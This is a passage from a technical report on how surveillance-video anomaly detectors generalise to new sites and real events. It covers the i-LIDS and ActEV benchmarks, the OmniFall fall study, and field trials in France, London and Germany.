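Experiments on low light have been less exact. *Decoupled Appearance and Motion Learning for Efficient Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Video* (2020) reports that a detector trained on ordinary Avenue footage performed worse on darkened frames and on frames with artificial rain. Performance fell less when the detector measured errors in its compressed features rather than in pixels, where every raindrop counts as an error.

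Darkening a daytime video doesn't fully reproduce night footage. At night, a real camera may switch to infrared, headlights may cross the picture, and fewer people are around. Artificial rain adds streaks but leaves out the umbrellas, wet lens and puddles that detectors must handle in real stations.

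## Tests at unseen sites and on real instead of acted events

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who ran a detector also held the test footage, so they could keep adjusting the detector until it did well. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have prevented this by keeping footage secret and testing other people's systems on it. But secret footage can still come from a place the developers already have footage of. If the developers of the walkway detector never see Tuesday's recording from the walkway camera, a test on that recording is fair but still in-distribution.

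### i-LIDS and the Gatwick footage

The UK Home Office launched the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) in 2006 to help government buyers choose video products. Its scenarios included bags left on an underground platform, suspiciously parked vehicles, people using a monitored doorway, and intruders in a "sterile zone" between two security fences. According to *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011), each of these scenarios had three equivalent sets of footage, each about 24 hours long. Manufacturers and academics could obtain two of them, and the Home Office kept the third for its own trials.

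A manufacturer first reported its system's score on the public test set, which had to be at least 0.7, and then lent the equipment to the Home Office. Staff played the private footage into it as an ordinary camera signal and logged the alarms. The system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm, and any later alarm counted as false. Several false alarms within five seconds counted as one. The score combined the hit rate r, here the share of events that set off an alarm, with the precision p:

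F1 = (α + 1) · r · p / (r + α · p)

The constant α, called the recall bias, sets how much missed events matter compared with false alarms. Suppose a system catches 90 of 100 events and raises 30 false alarms, so r is 0.9 and p is 0.75. F1 is then 0.82 with α = 1 and 0.88 with α = 10. The Home Office used a higher α for systems that only trigger a recording, because false alarms do less harm there than in a control room.

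These trials provided little evidence of how well systems work at new sites. Each scenario had only two or three camera views, according to the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* page, and manufacturers supplied a channel optimised for each view. People also acted out alarm events for some of the footage, so intruders presumably appeared in it far more often than they do between real security fences, which raises precision and therefore F1.

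Nobody outside the programme can easily repeat the trials. The Home Office never published the pass marks, and it stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, according to a notice on its *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide* page. BRE, a building research organisation, continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations.

i-LIDS also had a scenario for tracking people through an airport, with five cameras that covered places such as a café, a lift and an information desk. From 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this footage, recorded at Gatwick, for the surveillance event detection task in its annual video competition, TRECVID. Systems had to find actions such as running, embracing and putting down an object in a real crowd of passengers. The training and test footage came from the same five cameras, so the task tested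 systems on real behaviour but not at a new site.

### ActEV's known and unknown facilities

NIST's later programme, Activities in Extended Video (ActEV), made the site part of the test. It began in 2018, according to *TRECVID 2020* (2021), and supported a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan*, by Lee, Fiscus and colleagues (2021), sets out the rules for its most informative round. Developers submitted software, and NIST ran it on its own computers with footage the developers couldn't see. The software had to find 37 activities, including opening a car boot, putting down an object, stealing an object and abandoning a package. Most of the 37 are ordinary, so ActEV tests whether a system can recognise named actions more than whether it can judge what is suspicious.

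The known facility was a training centre for urban operations, where more than 100 actors performed the activities. Developers could train on public footage from it and study a site map and a 3D model. The hidden test set for this facility had 144 hours of video, including new views from cameras whose footage was not public. For the unknown facility, NIST used footage from different places and gave developers none of it. Their software got information about the cameras only when it ran.

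Lee and colleagues also describe a test with surprise activities. Before the test, the software had ten hours to learn to detect each new activity from a written description and at least one example clip. This is a much harder version of the missing-event tests on animated video, because the new activity also takes place at an unknown site.

### The ActEV metric

ActEV counts missed events but measures false alarms by how long they last. The miss probability is the number of missed events divided by the total number of events that occurred. A detection has to overlap an event by at least one second to count, or by half the event's length if the event is shorter than a second. One detection can't count for two events, so a system can't succeed by reporting a single detection that lasts all day.

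The time-based false alarm rate is:

T_fa = (1 / N_R) · Σ max(0, Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the number of detections the system reports in frame i, Rᵢ is the number of real events in that frame, and N_R is the number of frames in which the activity does not occur. Suppose someone opens a car boot three times in an hour of video, for 20 seconds each time. The other 3,540 seconds contain no such event, so a T_fa of 0.02 allows about 71 seconds of false detections. If two false detections overlap, the time they share counts twice.

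The programme's main measure was the miss probability at a T_fa of 0.02, averaged over the activities. The 0.02 limit applies to each activity separately, so a system detecting 37 activities could produce about 44 minutes of false detections for every hour of footage from one camera. Those minutes could consist of many alerts or only a few.

NIST ranked the public leaderboard by another figure, nAUDC, the average miss probability as T_fa goes from 0 to a limit a:

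nAUDC = (1/a) · ∫₀ᵃ P_miss(x) dx

The published results use a = 0.2. Nine-tenths of the range from 0 to 0.2 is looser than the programme's target of 0.02, so a system can rank well mainly by finding events when many false alarms are allowed.

NIST measures the miss probability at whichever threshold gives the required T_fa on the test footage. For the unknown facility, this effectively assumes that someone has already found the right threshold there. Like AUC, the metric therefore doesn't show whether the old site's threshold still works.

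### The same teams at both facilities

*Argus++* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) gives the leaderboards as of 1 November 2021. Nine teams had results for both facilities. The table shows the miss probability at a T_fa of 0.02, and the last column shows the loss in hit rate.

| Team | Known facility | Unknown facility | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus++ | 34.24% | 54.38% | 20.14 |
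| UCF | 37.93% | 53.72% | 15.79 |
| UMD | 45.44% | 59.38% | 13.94 |
| Visym Labs | 46.20% | 55.59% | 9.39 |
| UMD-Columbia | 47.16% | 59.75% | 12.59 |
| IBM-Purdue | 49.42% | 55.31% | 5.89 |
| UMCMU | 52.97% | 68.61% | 15.64 |
| Purdue | 58.53% | 72.94% | 14.41 |
| MINDS_JHU | 66.49% | 77.91% | 11.42 |

Every team missed a larger share of events at the unknown facility than at the known one, by 13 percentage points on average. Argus++, built by Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, caught about 66% of events at the known facility and 46% at the unknown one. AFCEA, a US defence and intelligence association, reported in *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors* that the programme had nearly reached its goal of detecting 75% of activities at a 2% false alarm rate. The November 2021 results fell short of that goal at both facilities, and by much more at the unknown one.

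The teams finished in mostly the same order at both facilities, with a rank correlation of 0.87, though IBM-Purdue rose from sixth place at the known facility to third at the unknown one. This comparison is better evidence than most of the cross-dataset ones, because it covers nine systems and the same list of activities at both facilities, and the developers couldn't choose a test that suited them. The best four teams were 12 points apart at the known facility but only two points apart at the unknown one, so the known-facility scores would have been a poor guide to how much better Argus++ was than Visym Labs at a new site.

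The gap reflects more than the effect of unfamiliarity. No team could train on footage from the unknown facility, so nobody knows how well a system would have done there if it had. The facility's cameras might be further away or its activities harder to see. Teams also had to submit their software separately for each facility, so a system's two scores may come from different versions. Argus++ took 41% of the video's running time to process footage from the known facility and 78% for the unknown one, even though NIST used newer graphics cards for the unknown one. The later version might have needed more computation, or the footage might have been busier.

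Teams can also adapt to a hidden site through repeated testing. They could submit a system every week and see its score. Yu and colleagues combined several recognition networks and used leaderboard feedback to confirm that the combination helped. Visym Labs missed 67.75% of events at the unknown facility in an earlier challenge and 55.59% by November. Some of that progress probably carries over to other sites, but some may come from choosing whatever happened to work on this footage. Measuring how much carries over would require a test at a new unknown facility.

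More varied training footage seems to be one improvement that carries over to new footage. *Fine-grained Activities of People Worldwide* (2022) compares a system trained only on ActEV's public footage with the same system trained on that footage plus clips of the same activities from a separate collection. The additional clips improved the result on ActEV's hidden data by 32% at a T_fa of 0.2, which is ten times looser than the programme's target.

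### After 2021

Later ActEV rounds were easier to enter but no longer tested unfamiliar sites. From 2022, participants downloaded the test videos, ran their systems on their own computers and sent in the output. The NIST page *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* shows that the 2024 round used only the known facility and the same test set as in 2022 and 2023. That set contains 16 hours of video and 20 activities (Awad, Fiscus and colleagues, *TRECVID 2024*, 2025). Participants had to promise not to watch the videos to work out the answers.

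The metric also changed, to the miss probability at 0.1 false alarms per minute for each activity, or six an hour. Fiscus, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported in *TRECVID22 Activity Detection in Extended Video Task Summary* that the best of six teams missed 58% of events, the second missed 78%, and the other four missed at least 96%. When the system also had to locate the event in the picture, the best team missed 63%. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2021, because the false alarm measure, the activities and the test videos all differed. Fiscus and colleagues listed new cameras, unknown facilities and surprise activities as challenges for future rounds.

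ActEV's test conditions also differed from live use. In the 2021 round, software could process the entire collection before returning any detections, whereas a guard needs an alert while the event is happening. *From Leaderboard to Operations* (Ravichandran, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes efforts since March 2021 to move the programme's systems into operational settings, which required resolving conflicts between the evaluation framework and operational requirements.

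### Training on staged falls and testing on real accidents

ActEV's known-facility footage includes actors, which raises the question of whether a detector that recognises acted events also recognises real ones. Datasets of falls mostly show healthy volunteers falling on purpose, because recording real falls by frail people is difficult and ethically fraught. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors trained on such footage find real accidents.

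They relabelled eight staged datasets, which show 101 people from 29 camera views, using one list of 16 classes. For the real accidents, they selected 818 clips from a collection of web videos in which something goes wrong, and kept 70% of the clips for testing. The labels distinguish falling from remaining on the ground afterwards, which matters because someone who can't get up needs help even if the system missed the fall.

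Schneider and colleagues then trained the same video network, VideoMAE, separately on seven of the staged datasets. The table shows the share of falls and fallen states that each version found, first in staged videos from its own dataset and then in the real accidents. The last column shows the share of other real clips that each version wrongly labelled as falls.

| Trained on | Falls found, staged | Falls found, real | Fallen found, staged | Fallen found, real | False-positive rate for falls, real |
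|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 91.2% | 51.1% | 92.0% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| UP-Fall | 57.9% | 9.5% | 40.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Le2i | 100% | 56.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
| GMDCSA24 | 76.5% | 37.8% | 76.5% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| EDF | 100% | 15.6% | 65.0% | 18.9% | 1.4% |
| OCCU | 100% | 8.7% | 100% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| CaucaFall | 100% | 8.0% | 100% | 11.2% | 1.1% |

On average, the hit rate for falls dropped from 89% to 27%, and for the fallen state from 82% to 15%. Some of the perfect staged scores come from very narrow tests, such as CaucaFall, which has 100 videos of ten people, all from one camera view.

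Most of the detectors failed by missing falls and raised few false alarms. In the tests with generated normal videos, by contrast, detectors flagged ordinary activity. VideoMAE outputs the most likely of the 16 classes, so nobody adjusted a threshold for the new footage. A lower threshold for falls might catch some of the missed ones while raising more false alarms, but the hit rates alone don't show how many.

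### How much of the loss comes from acting

The real accidents differ from the staged falls in much more than intent. Many happen outdoors, and the camera often moves. Schneider and colleagues also tested the network trained on CMDFall on the other staged datasets, which helps to separate these effects. F1 here gives equal weight to hit rate and precision, as the i-LIDS formula does with α = 1.

| CMDFall-trained network tested on | F1 for falls | F1 for the fallen state |
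|---|---|---|
| CMDFall (staged) | 93.0% | 90.9% |
| UP-Fall (staged) | 21.1% | 62.4% |
| Le2i (staged) | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| GMDCSA24 (staged) | 61.1% | 69.2% |
| EDF (staged) | 9.5% | 76.9% |
| OCCU (staged) | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| CaucaFall (staged) | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Real accidents | 52.3% | 16.6% |

For falls, the average score on the six unfamiliar staged datasets is 42%, which is lower than the score on real accidents. A change of room, camera and volunteers can therefore lower the score as much as the move to real accidents does, so the drop for falls is weak evidence that acting is the problem. For the fallen state, the average is 67% on the unfamiliar staged datasets but the score is 17% on real accidents, so a new setting alone doesn't explain the low score on real accidents.

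Staging is a plausible explanation, because volunteers usually get up right after a fall, so the training footage contains few examples of people staying down. Volunteers also fall indoors, in view of a fixed camera and often with safety equipment, whereas a real victim may end up in snow or half hidden by furniture. F1 also depends on how common each class is in a test, so differences between individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern.

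More varied training footage helped more than additional hours of the same kind. CMDFall has about 50 hours of video, counting every camera view, and the combined staged datasets provided up to 61.5 hours for training. Yet training on the combined set instead of CMDFall raised F1 on the real accidents from 52.3% to 61.2% for falls and from 16.6% to 39.4% for the fallen state.

Schneider and colleagues also generated 12,000 five-second clips with a video model, varying the person's age, the surroundings, the camera angle and the cause of the fall. They had to specify startled or panicked expressions because the model tended to make people smile as they fell. In some clips, the person stays on the ground.

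| Trained on | F1 for falls, real accidents | F1 for the fallen state, real accidents |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 52.3% | 16.6% |
| All staged datasets | 61.2% | 39.4% |
| Generated clips | 64.2% | 42.3% |
| Staged and generated | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| Staged, generated and some real accidents | 76.0% | 53.6% |

A buyer who tested only on staged footage could have chosen the wrong detector. On CMDFall's staged test footage, the network trained on generated clips had an F1 of 34.6% for the fallen state, compared with 90.9% for the one trained on CMDFall. On the real accidents, the network trained on generated clips did better by more than 25 points.

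The real training set in the last row of the table had only about 80 clips, a tenth of the 818, yet it raised the F1 for falls by more than 10 points. Adding 12,000 generated clips to the staged footage had raised it by 4.4. But the 80 clips come from the same web collection as the test clips, so part of the gain may come from learning what that collection looks like. Footage from a care home would be a better check.

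### Fights and shoplifting

The figures for falls can't be applied to fights or shoplifting, because acting changes those events in other ways. A volunteer asked to hide a bottle knows the recording is supposed to show it, and may hide it near the camera in one clear movement. A real shoplifter has reason to turn away, use a coat or trolley as cover, and wait until the aisle is empty. People in a staged fight hold back their punches and start on cue. In a real fight, bystanders may block the view, and the first shove may look like horseplay. A detector trained on the acted versions could learn to rely on movements that are rare in real cases.

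Acted footage has the advantage that the script records what happened and when. This is often unclear in real shoplifting footage, as the disputed theft videos in UCF-Crime showed, so a low score on real thefts may partly reflect doubtful labels.

Testers can keep some of this certainty by staging events in otherwise realistic footage. According to Awad and colleagues, the ActEV videos are long and continuous, often show people from far away, and contain both scripted and unscripted activity. A detector tested on them has to handle small figures and long stretches in which nothing relevant happens, but not people who are trying to avoid the camera.

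Real clips from the web are selected in a different way. Schneider and colleagues chose videos with a clearly visible fall, which people had uploaded because something went wrong. The researchers call the collection a close available substitute for falls by elderly people, but someone who slips on a ski slope moves differently from a frail person who slides off a chair. The test portion lasts 1.8 hours, far too short to show how often a detector would raise a false alarm during quiet nights in a care home. Measuring that requires leaving the detector running on live cameras, as operators in France did with software meant to detect a person on the ground.

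## What field trials of deployed systems recorded

Software for detecting a person on the ground failed in both Paris and Cannes during a national trial that France ran around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. In Paris, it never got beyond the set-up stage. It classified any object of about the right size as a person, so the police left that function out of live monitoring. In Cannes, another supplier's version classified the pavement as someone lying down.

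The official assessment is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées au moyen de systèmes* (2025). The committee included members of parliament, academics, lawyers and representatives of the organisations that used the software. Its members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games.

### Eight permitted events

A May 2023 law allowed software to analyse surveillance footage in real time, but only to protect large sports, recreational and cultural events, and without facial recognition. A decree listed the eight things the software was allowed to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusion into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires.

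Four organisations took part. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used software from Videtics. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which shows the appeal of such software. From April to December 2024, the four ran the software at 33 events in about 70 places. Their largest deployments add up to about 800 cameras. RATP analysed at most 300 cameras at once, but it changed the selection every two or three days and so covered 830 during the Olympics alone.

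The suppliers had trained the software on short clips. It didn't learn from the live footage, and operators couldn't legally collect new training footage. The suppliers improved their software after early feedback, but only some of those updates were ready for the Games. The trial therefore mostly tested detectors that had been trained elsewhere and adjusted through their settings.

For each camera, staff chose the events to look for, drew the zones in which to detect them and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. They then ran the software on live footage without acting on its alerts and corrected the settings. An interior ministry official had to supervise this work. SNCF initially spent nearly two weeks on the setup before each deployment, RATP spent ten days before the Olympics, and Cannes had four days before its film festival.

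An alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event, but didn't mark anything in the picture, so the operator had to find the cause. RATP would have liked the software to highlight it. SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without that influence.

### Results by operator and event

The table gives the main counts that the Comité d'évaluation collected. "Share false" is one minus precision. The last column counts the alerts that each operator considered relevant to its work.

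| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False | Share false | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| SNCF, all 56 live days | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% | – |
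| SNCF, all 56 live days | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% | – |

The Paris police counted 55 useful alerts across their four event types. They kept no statistics during the Olympics, because they felt officers weren't yet familiar enough with the software.

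The software worked best at detecting intrusion, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. These functions depend on where people are, which way they move or how many there are, so the software doesn't have to interpret what they are doing. At SNCF, it detected people crossing the tracks, including one in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord. Committee members at an Olympic site saw that a single step the wrong way could set off the wrong-direction alert.

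SNCF's figures are not fully consistent. It reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were true, so at most 197 were false. Of these, 168 were object alerts, which leaves at most 29 false intrusion alerts during the Games. The remaining live days had only 179 intrusion alerts in total, too few to account for the other 204 or more false ones. The overall pattern is the same at RATP, so the inconsistency casts doubt on the exact percentages more than on the ranking of events.

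RATP had 516 false alerts in 20 days on 250 to 300 cameras, or roughly one per camera every ten to twelve days. The later ActEV rounds measured missed events at a threshold that allowed six false alarms an hour for each activity. A railway operator with hundreds of cameras couldn't handle that many, so a system's ActEV score is little help in predicting how many events it would catch at a threshold like RATP's.

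### Why abandoned objects were difficult

SNCF received 270 object alerts during the Olympics, of which 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of the false alerts, and reflections, puddles or light caused 35. Another 81 alerts were correct but concerned cleaning equipment, such as buckets and brooms. Only 21 alerts, about one in 13, concerned something that SNCF wanted to check.

Staff calibrated the software at the Gare du Nord before the station changed for the Games, and some of the furniture arrived afterwards. Heavy rain left puddles.

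Detecting abandoned luggage is also hard in a station that never changes. The software has to recognise an object, detect whether anyone is near it and wait for a set time, such as a minute. It can miss an owner who is sitting down, partly hidden by the luggage or wearing clothes close to the colour of the floor, which causes a false alert. If a stranger stands next to an abandoned bag, the software may treat the stranger as the owner and raise no alert. It can't tell people apart, so it works best when the space around the object is empty, which is uncommon in a busy station.

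The software also sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee considered this more serious than confusion with furniture.

RATP wants suppliers to train the software on footage from its network. This would probably help the software recognise benches and cleaning machines, which look much the same from day to day, but wouldn't help it distinguish an owner from a passer-by.

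### Weather, darkness and camera position

Staff calibrated the software in fine weather before the Olympics, but the Games opened in heavy rain, and operators had to switch off some cameras for a time. The Paris police found during the Olympics that the software worked much less well at night, though it could use infrared images. This is a serious limitation for railways, where most track intrusions happen at night.

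Many errors occurred because a camera flattens a scene. A person standing safely on a platform may appear with their head and chest over the track, and if the forbidden zone covers the whole track, the software reports an intrusion. Staff can draw a smaller zone, but it may miss someone sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track, who is in danger but also appears partly on the platform. At SNCF, the software also reported passengers getting on and off trains as people on the track.

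A camera mounted high on a wall is harder to steal or knock, but people look smaller and the angle is steeper, which made it harder to count people in a dense crowd. Density detection also worked less well when the camera was too close to show whole bodies. If a collision or maintenance work moves a camera, its detection zones no longer cover the intended places, and the system produces false alerts and misses events until someone recalibrates it.

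The network connection also affected detection. Some of the Paris police's cameras sent their footage over the 4G mobile network, which couldn't always carry enough frames per second. In Cannes, the software sometimes couldn't determine a vehicle's direction if the picture skipped while the vehicle was moving slowly or turning round.

Moving branches, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts on the wooded riverbank at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the police watched an area closed to the public. The software generally did better in metro and station corridors than in the open, perhaps because of where the cameras were.

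People who reviewed the alerts afterwards gave these explanations. The reviewers could identify likely causes but couldn't tell how much each one contributed, because rain, extra furniture and larger crowds all appeared at about the same time.

### The Cannes festival and the events after it

The worst results came from the Cannes film festival in May 2024. In 13 days, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or about 170 per camera per day. The one municipal police officer on duty at any time received an average of two alarms a minute. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. Nobody dealt with the other 11,555, so a real incident among them could have gone unnoticed.

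RATP's 300 cameras together produced only about 100 alerts a day. Cannes had less time for calibration, its cameras covered a crowded festival, and it tried functions that RATP never used, so the difference between the two doesn't show that Wintics makes better software than Videtics.

Only the intrusion and direction functions worked at the festival, and everyone detected in a forbidden zone was a security guard. The fire detector reacted to car headlights, flashing lights on emergency vehicles, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. The committee doesn't specify which of these occurred in Cannes and which in Paris. The firearm detector reacted to outstretched arms and to a person scratching their nose, and missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body.

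Cannes tested the software again later that year at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and a Christmas market. City staff chose fixed cameras that were not too high, the supplier improved the settings, and a national police officer who knew the area joined the preparations. Staff also raised the alert threshold and gave the operators a better workstation. The software then detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed at the festival. It also detected children's toy guns. Officers who had found the first version discouraging now wanted to continue.

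New mistakes also appeared. At the marathon, the supplier had set up the direction detector backwards and couldn't fix it before the race ended. At the awards ceremony, some of the forbidden zones were in the wrong places because the organisers and the police hadn't coordinated well enough.

The committee describes the improvement without giving alert counts to compare with the festival's. The higher threshold could by itself explain a fall in alerts. The newly detected rifles are better evidence of improvement, since a higher threshold alone would make such detections less likely. The system probably detected the rifles because the lower cameras gave a clearer view. The Christmas market also lasted longer than the other events, which gave staff time to correct the settings.

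Only one alert in Cannes led officers to check something on site. It came from that market's funfair and concerned a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall.

Weapon detection is closer to recognising objects than to judging behaviour, but it can still raise false alarms and miss real weapons. At the Christmas market, the software mistook pushchairs and bag straps for guns. Many schools in the United States have bought Evolv weapon scanners, which use sensors at an entrance instead of surveillance cameras. The Comité d'évaluation reports that later tests showed these scanners failed to detect knives, and that the Federal Trade Commission took action against the company for misleading claims.

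### Technically and operationally false alerts

The committee distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as reporting a puddle as a suitcase. An operational false positive is an alert that matches the system's settings but does not help staff, such as one about an authorised worker on the track.

Precision can vary greatly depending on whether it counts technically correct alerts or alerts relevant to operations. For intrusion at RATP, 79% of alerts were technically correct, but only 0.7% were relevant to operations. For crowd density, the figures were 88% and 0.3%. For abandoned objects at SNCF during the Olympics, they were 38% and 8%.

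The low operational figures reflect how the operators judged alerts as well as how the software performed. At RATP, "relevant" meant that operators passed the alert to the security control room, and during the Games the stations were full of staff and police who could deal with a problem themselves. The same alert might have been valuable on an ordinary night with nobody on the platform. SNCF judged relevance by the object, and considered a closed bag or a gas bottle worth checking but not a bucket whose contents were visible. The two operators' percentages therefore aren't comparable.

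Whether an alert is technically correct can also be a matter of judgement. If a suitcase stands alone in the picture for a minute while its owner waits just outside the camera's view, an alert fits the software's rule even though nobody has abandoned the suitcase. The committee thought such an alert could reasonably count as correct, since an operator can check a neighbouring camera.

Repeated alerts also affect the counts, because RATP allowed a new alert from the same camera, zone and event type after 30 seconds. A repair crew working in a forbidden zone for ten minutes could therefore produce about 20 technically correct alerts. The 1,222 correct intrusion alerts may represent far fewer intrusions, and precision calculated per incident could be quite different from 79%.

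### Missed events and suppressed alerts

None of these figures is a hit rate. Measuring a hit rate requires knowing which events the software missed, either by watching the same footage or by comparing the alerts with an independent record. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but operators carried out only a few.

SNCF compared the alerts with incident reports from its control room. It found no reported incident that a camera in the trial should have detected. For instance, the Gare de Lyon had problems with overcrowding on 30 July, but they were outside the view of the cameras set up for density. This check is weak because incidents missed by both the software and the staff wouldn't appear in either record.

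At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols that had entered the forbidden area. Committee members asked whether it had missed any others. The police hadn't checked, but did so on request and found no other patrols had entered. Detecting both is encouraging, but two events are far too few to estimate a hit rate. The committee also wanted staff to leave bags or walk into forbidden zones on purpose, which would have produced many more known events with little effort.

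The lack of hit rates matters more because operators deliberately set some thresholds high. For crowd density, a typical setting required more than ten people and over five per square metre, and the festival in Cannes produced no density alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it got no alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two such alerts in the whole trial, and the software had trouble distinguishing a rush from a group walking the same way.

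During the Paralympics, the Paris police recorded two crowd movements and no false positives. This is almost no evidence of whether the software works, because a detector that never raises an alert also has no false positives. The density results are more informative because they include hundreds of alerts, but nobody knows how many dangerous crowds fell below the threshold.

Operators also chose where to use the software. SNCF left out stations with many guards, where the software would add little, and stations where nobody could arrive in time to respond. Like RATP, it tested only the four event types it needed. These decisions were sensible for a working railway, but they mean the results don't represent performance on an average camera.

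### Laboratory tests and practical value

Before awarding the contracts, France's national testing laboratory, LNE, tested five competing products in two rounds on footage that the interior ministry had made for the purpose. The committee reports that results in real use differed from those in the laboratory, which it attributes to differences in camera position, weather, light, crowds and furniture. Its report gives no laboratory scores, so readers cannot calculate a generalisation gap to compare with those from public datasets.

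The laboratory results had limited influence on the choice of supplier. Detection performance in the tests counted for about 37% of the overall mark, and price for 40%. Wintics acknowledged that its detector for people on the ground was poor, and pointed out that this was known when the contracts were awarded. The ministry thought it useful to test the function anyway.

SNCF's own stations provide a better comparison. During 23 days of calibration, 437 of 662 alerts (66%) were false. After the software went live, 43% of alerts for intrusions and abandoned objects combined were false. Better settings probably account for some of this improvement, but the mix of stations and event types may also have changed. About two-thirds of the live alerts for abandoned objects were still false.

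The trial cost about €880,000, but the software led to very few interventions. SNCF counted seven, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. The Paris police counted one, at Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP claims 62 interventions based on alerts, but the committee says these were cases that operators sent to the control room for further checks, and that only some led to an intervention.

The exceptional number of police and staff at the Games partly explains this. The software was most useful where too few people were present to watch the whole area but enough were nearby to respond, as at Vaires-sur-Marne. One Paris police officer said during the Olympics that the technology might be the future but wasn't the present. Staff at SNCF and RATP were mostly positive, and five of SNCF's six video operators wanted further trials.

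### Legal status in late 2026

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The French Senate found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. A bill for the 2030 Winter Games then set a new end date of 31 December 2027. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the trial a year earlier, but it failed.

In 2026 parliament considered RIPOST, a broader public-order bill. Its article 19 would extend and widen the trial, according to the record of a May sitting (Sénat, 2026). According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the trial would continue until 2030, and the software would be allowed at other kinds of event and at certain places exposed to serious danger.

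Parliament adopted the law, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it that summer. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the technology, lists algorithmic video surveillance among the main measures adopted. Using such software at public events therefore remained legal in France in late 2026.

### Willesden Green and the German trials

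Transport for London (TfL) had already run a longer trial at a single Underground station, Willesden Green, from October 2022 to September 2023. In its end-of-trial report, TfL calls this its first use of behaviour detection on live camera footage to send real-time alerts to staff. It took advice from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure and had found that using a large station in central London caused several problems. A smaller station made the trial easier to run, but a success there would be weaker evidence that the system would work at the busiest stations.

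Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, relaying *Wired*'s reporting, says the trial used 11 algorithms and produced more than 44,000 alerts. Station staff received 19,000 of them in real time. Most alerts concerned fare evasion, with over 26,000 in eleven months, according to an article quoted in the rail forum discussion *AI CCTV analysis at Willesden Green*. These totals don't show how many alerts were correct, so they can't be compared with the French results for accuracy.

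The two trials also differed in how the detectors learned. For fare evasion, TfL staff went through several hours of camera footage and marked people who jumped over barriers, crawled under them or followed someone else through. The French operators could adjust only their detectors' settings. If the TfL footage came from Willesden Green, the detector had examples of fare evasion at the same barriers, so that part of the trial was close to an in-distribution test.

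TfL couldn't train a detector for aggression in the same way, so it looked for people with both arms raised, a posture it associated with aggressive behaviour. In a comparison with other countries, the Comité d'évaluation notes that passengers set off the alert several times just by lifting an arm. This problem comes from the choice of what to detect. Even a perfect detector of raised arms would flag someone waving or stretching, and would miss someone who kept their arms low while shoving another person.

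Police officers showed weapons to the cameras at Willesden Green outside opening hours so that the algorithms could learn to recognise them. Staged examples like these have the same cameras and background the system will be used with, but people who are acting may not behave as they would in a real incident.

German police forces have tried behaviour detection in public squares and streets. The same comparison describes a pilot project that began in Mannheim in late 2018 and a three-month trial on Hamburg's Hansaplatz from July 2023. The Hamburg system looks for patterns of behaviour typical of crime and doesn't use facial recognition. The comparison gives no alert counts or error rates for either city, so it doesn't show how well the systems work.

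All the French results come from software the suppliers had trained to detect a fixed list of events. The committee thinks the contract's technical restrictions may have discouraged companies with more advanced products from bidding. It expects newer systems to combine language models with vision-language models, and to perform much better but be harder to regulate.

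## Tests of vision-language models without local training

A vision-language model can take its list of events to detect from a written prompt, so a station could in principle start using one without collecting any training footage. Researchers call a test zero-shot if the model was not trained on the dataset used for the test. A zero-shot detector isn't necessarily training-free, because it may have been trained on anomaly videos from other datasets.

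### From a prompt to an anomaly score

The software cuts the video into short pieces and takes a few frames from each. In *MoG-VLM* (2026), the model that makes the judgement receives only another model's caption and a prompt listing events such as fighting, shoplifting, falls, unattended bags and trespassing. If the caption omits an unattended bag, the judging model cannot detect it.

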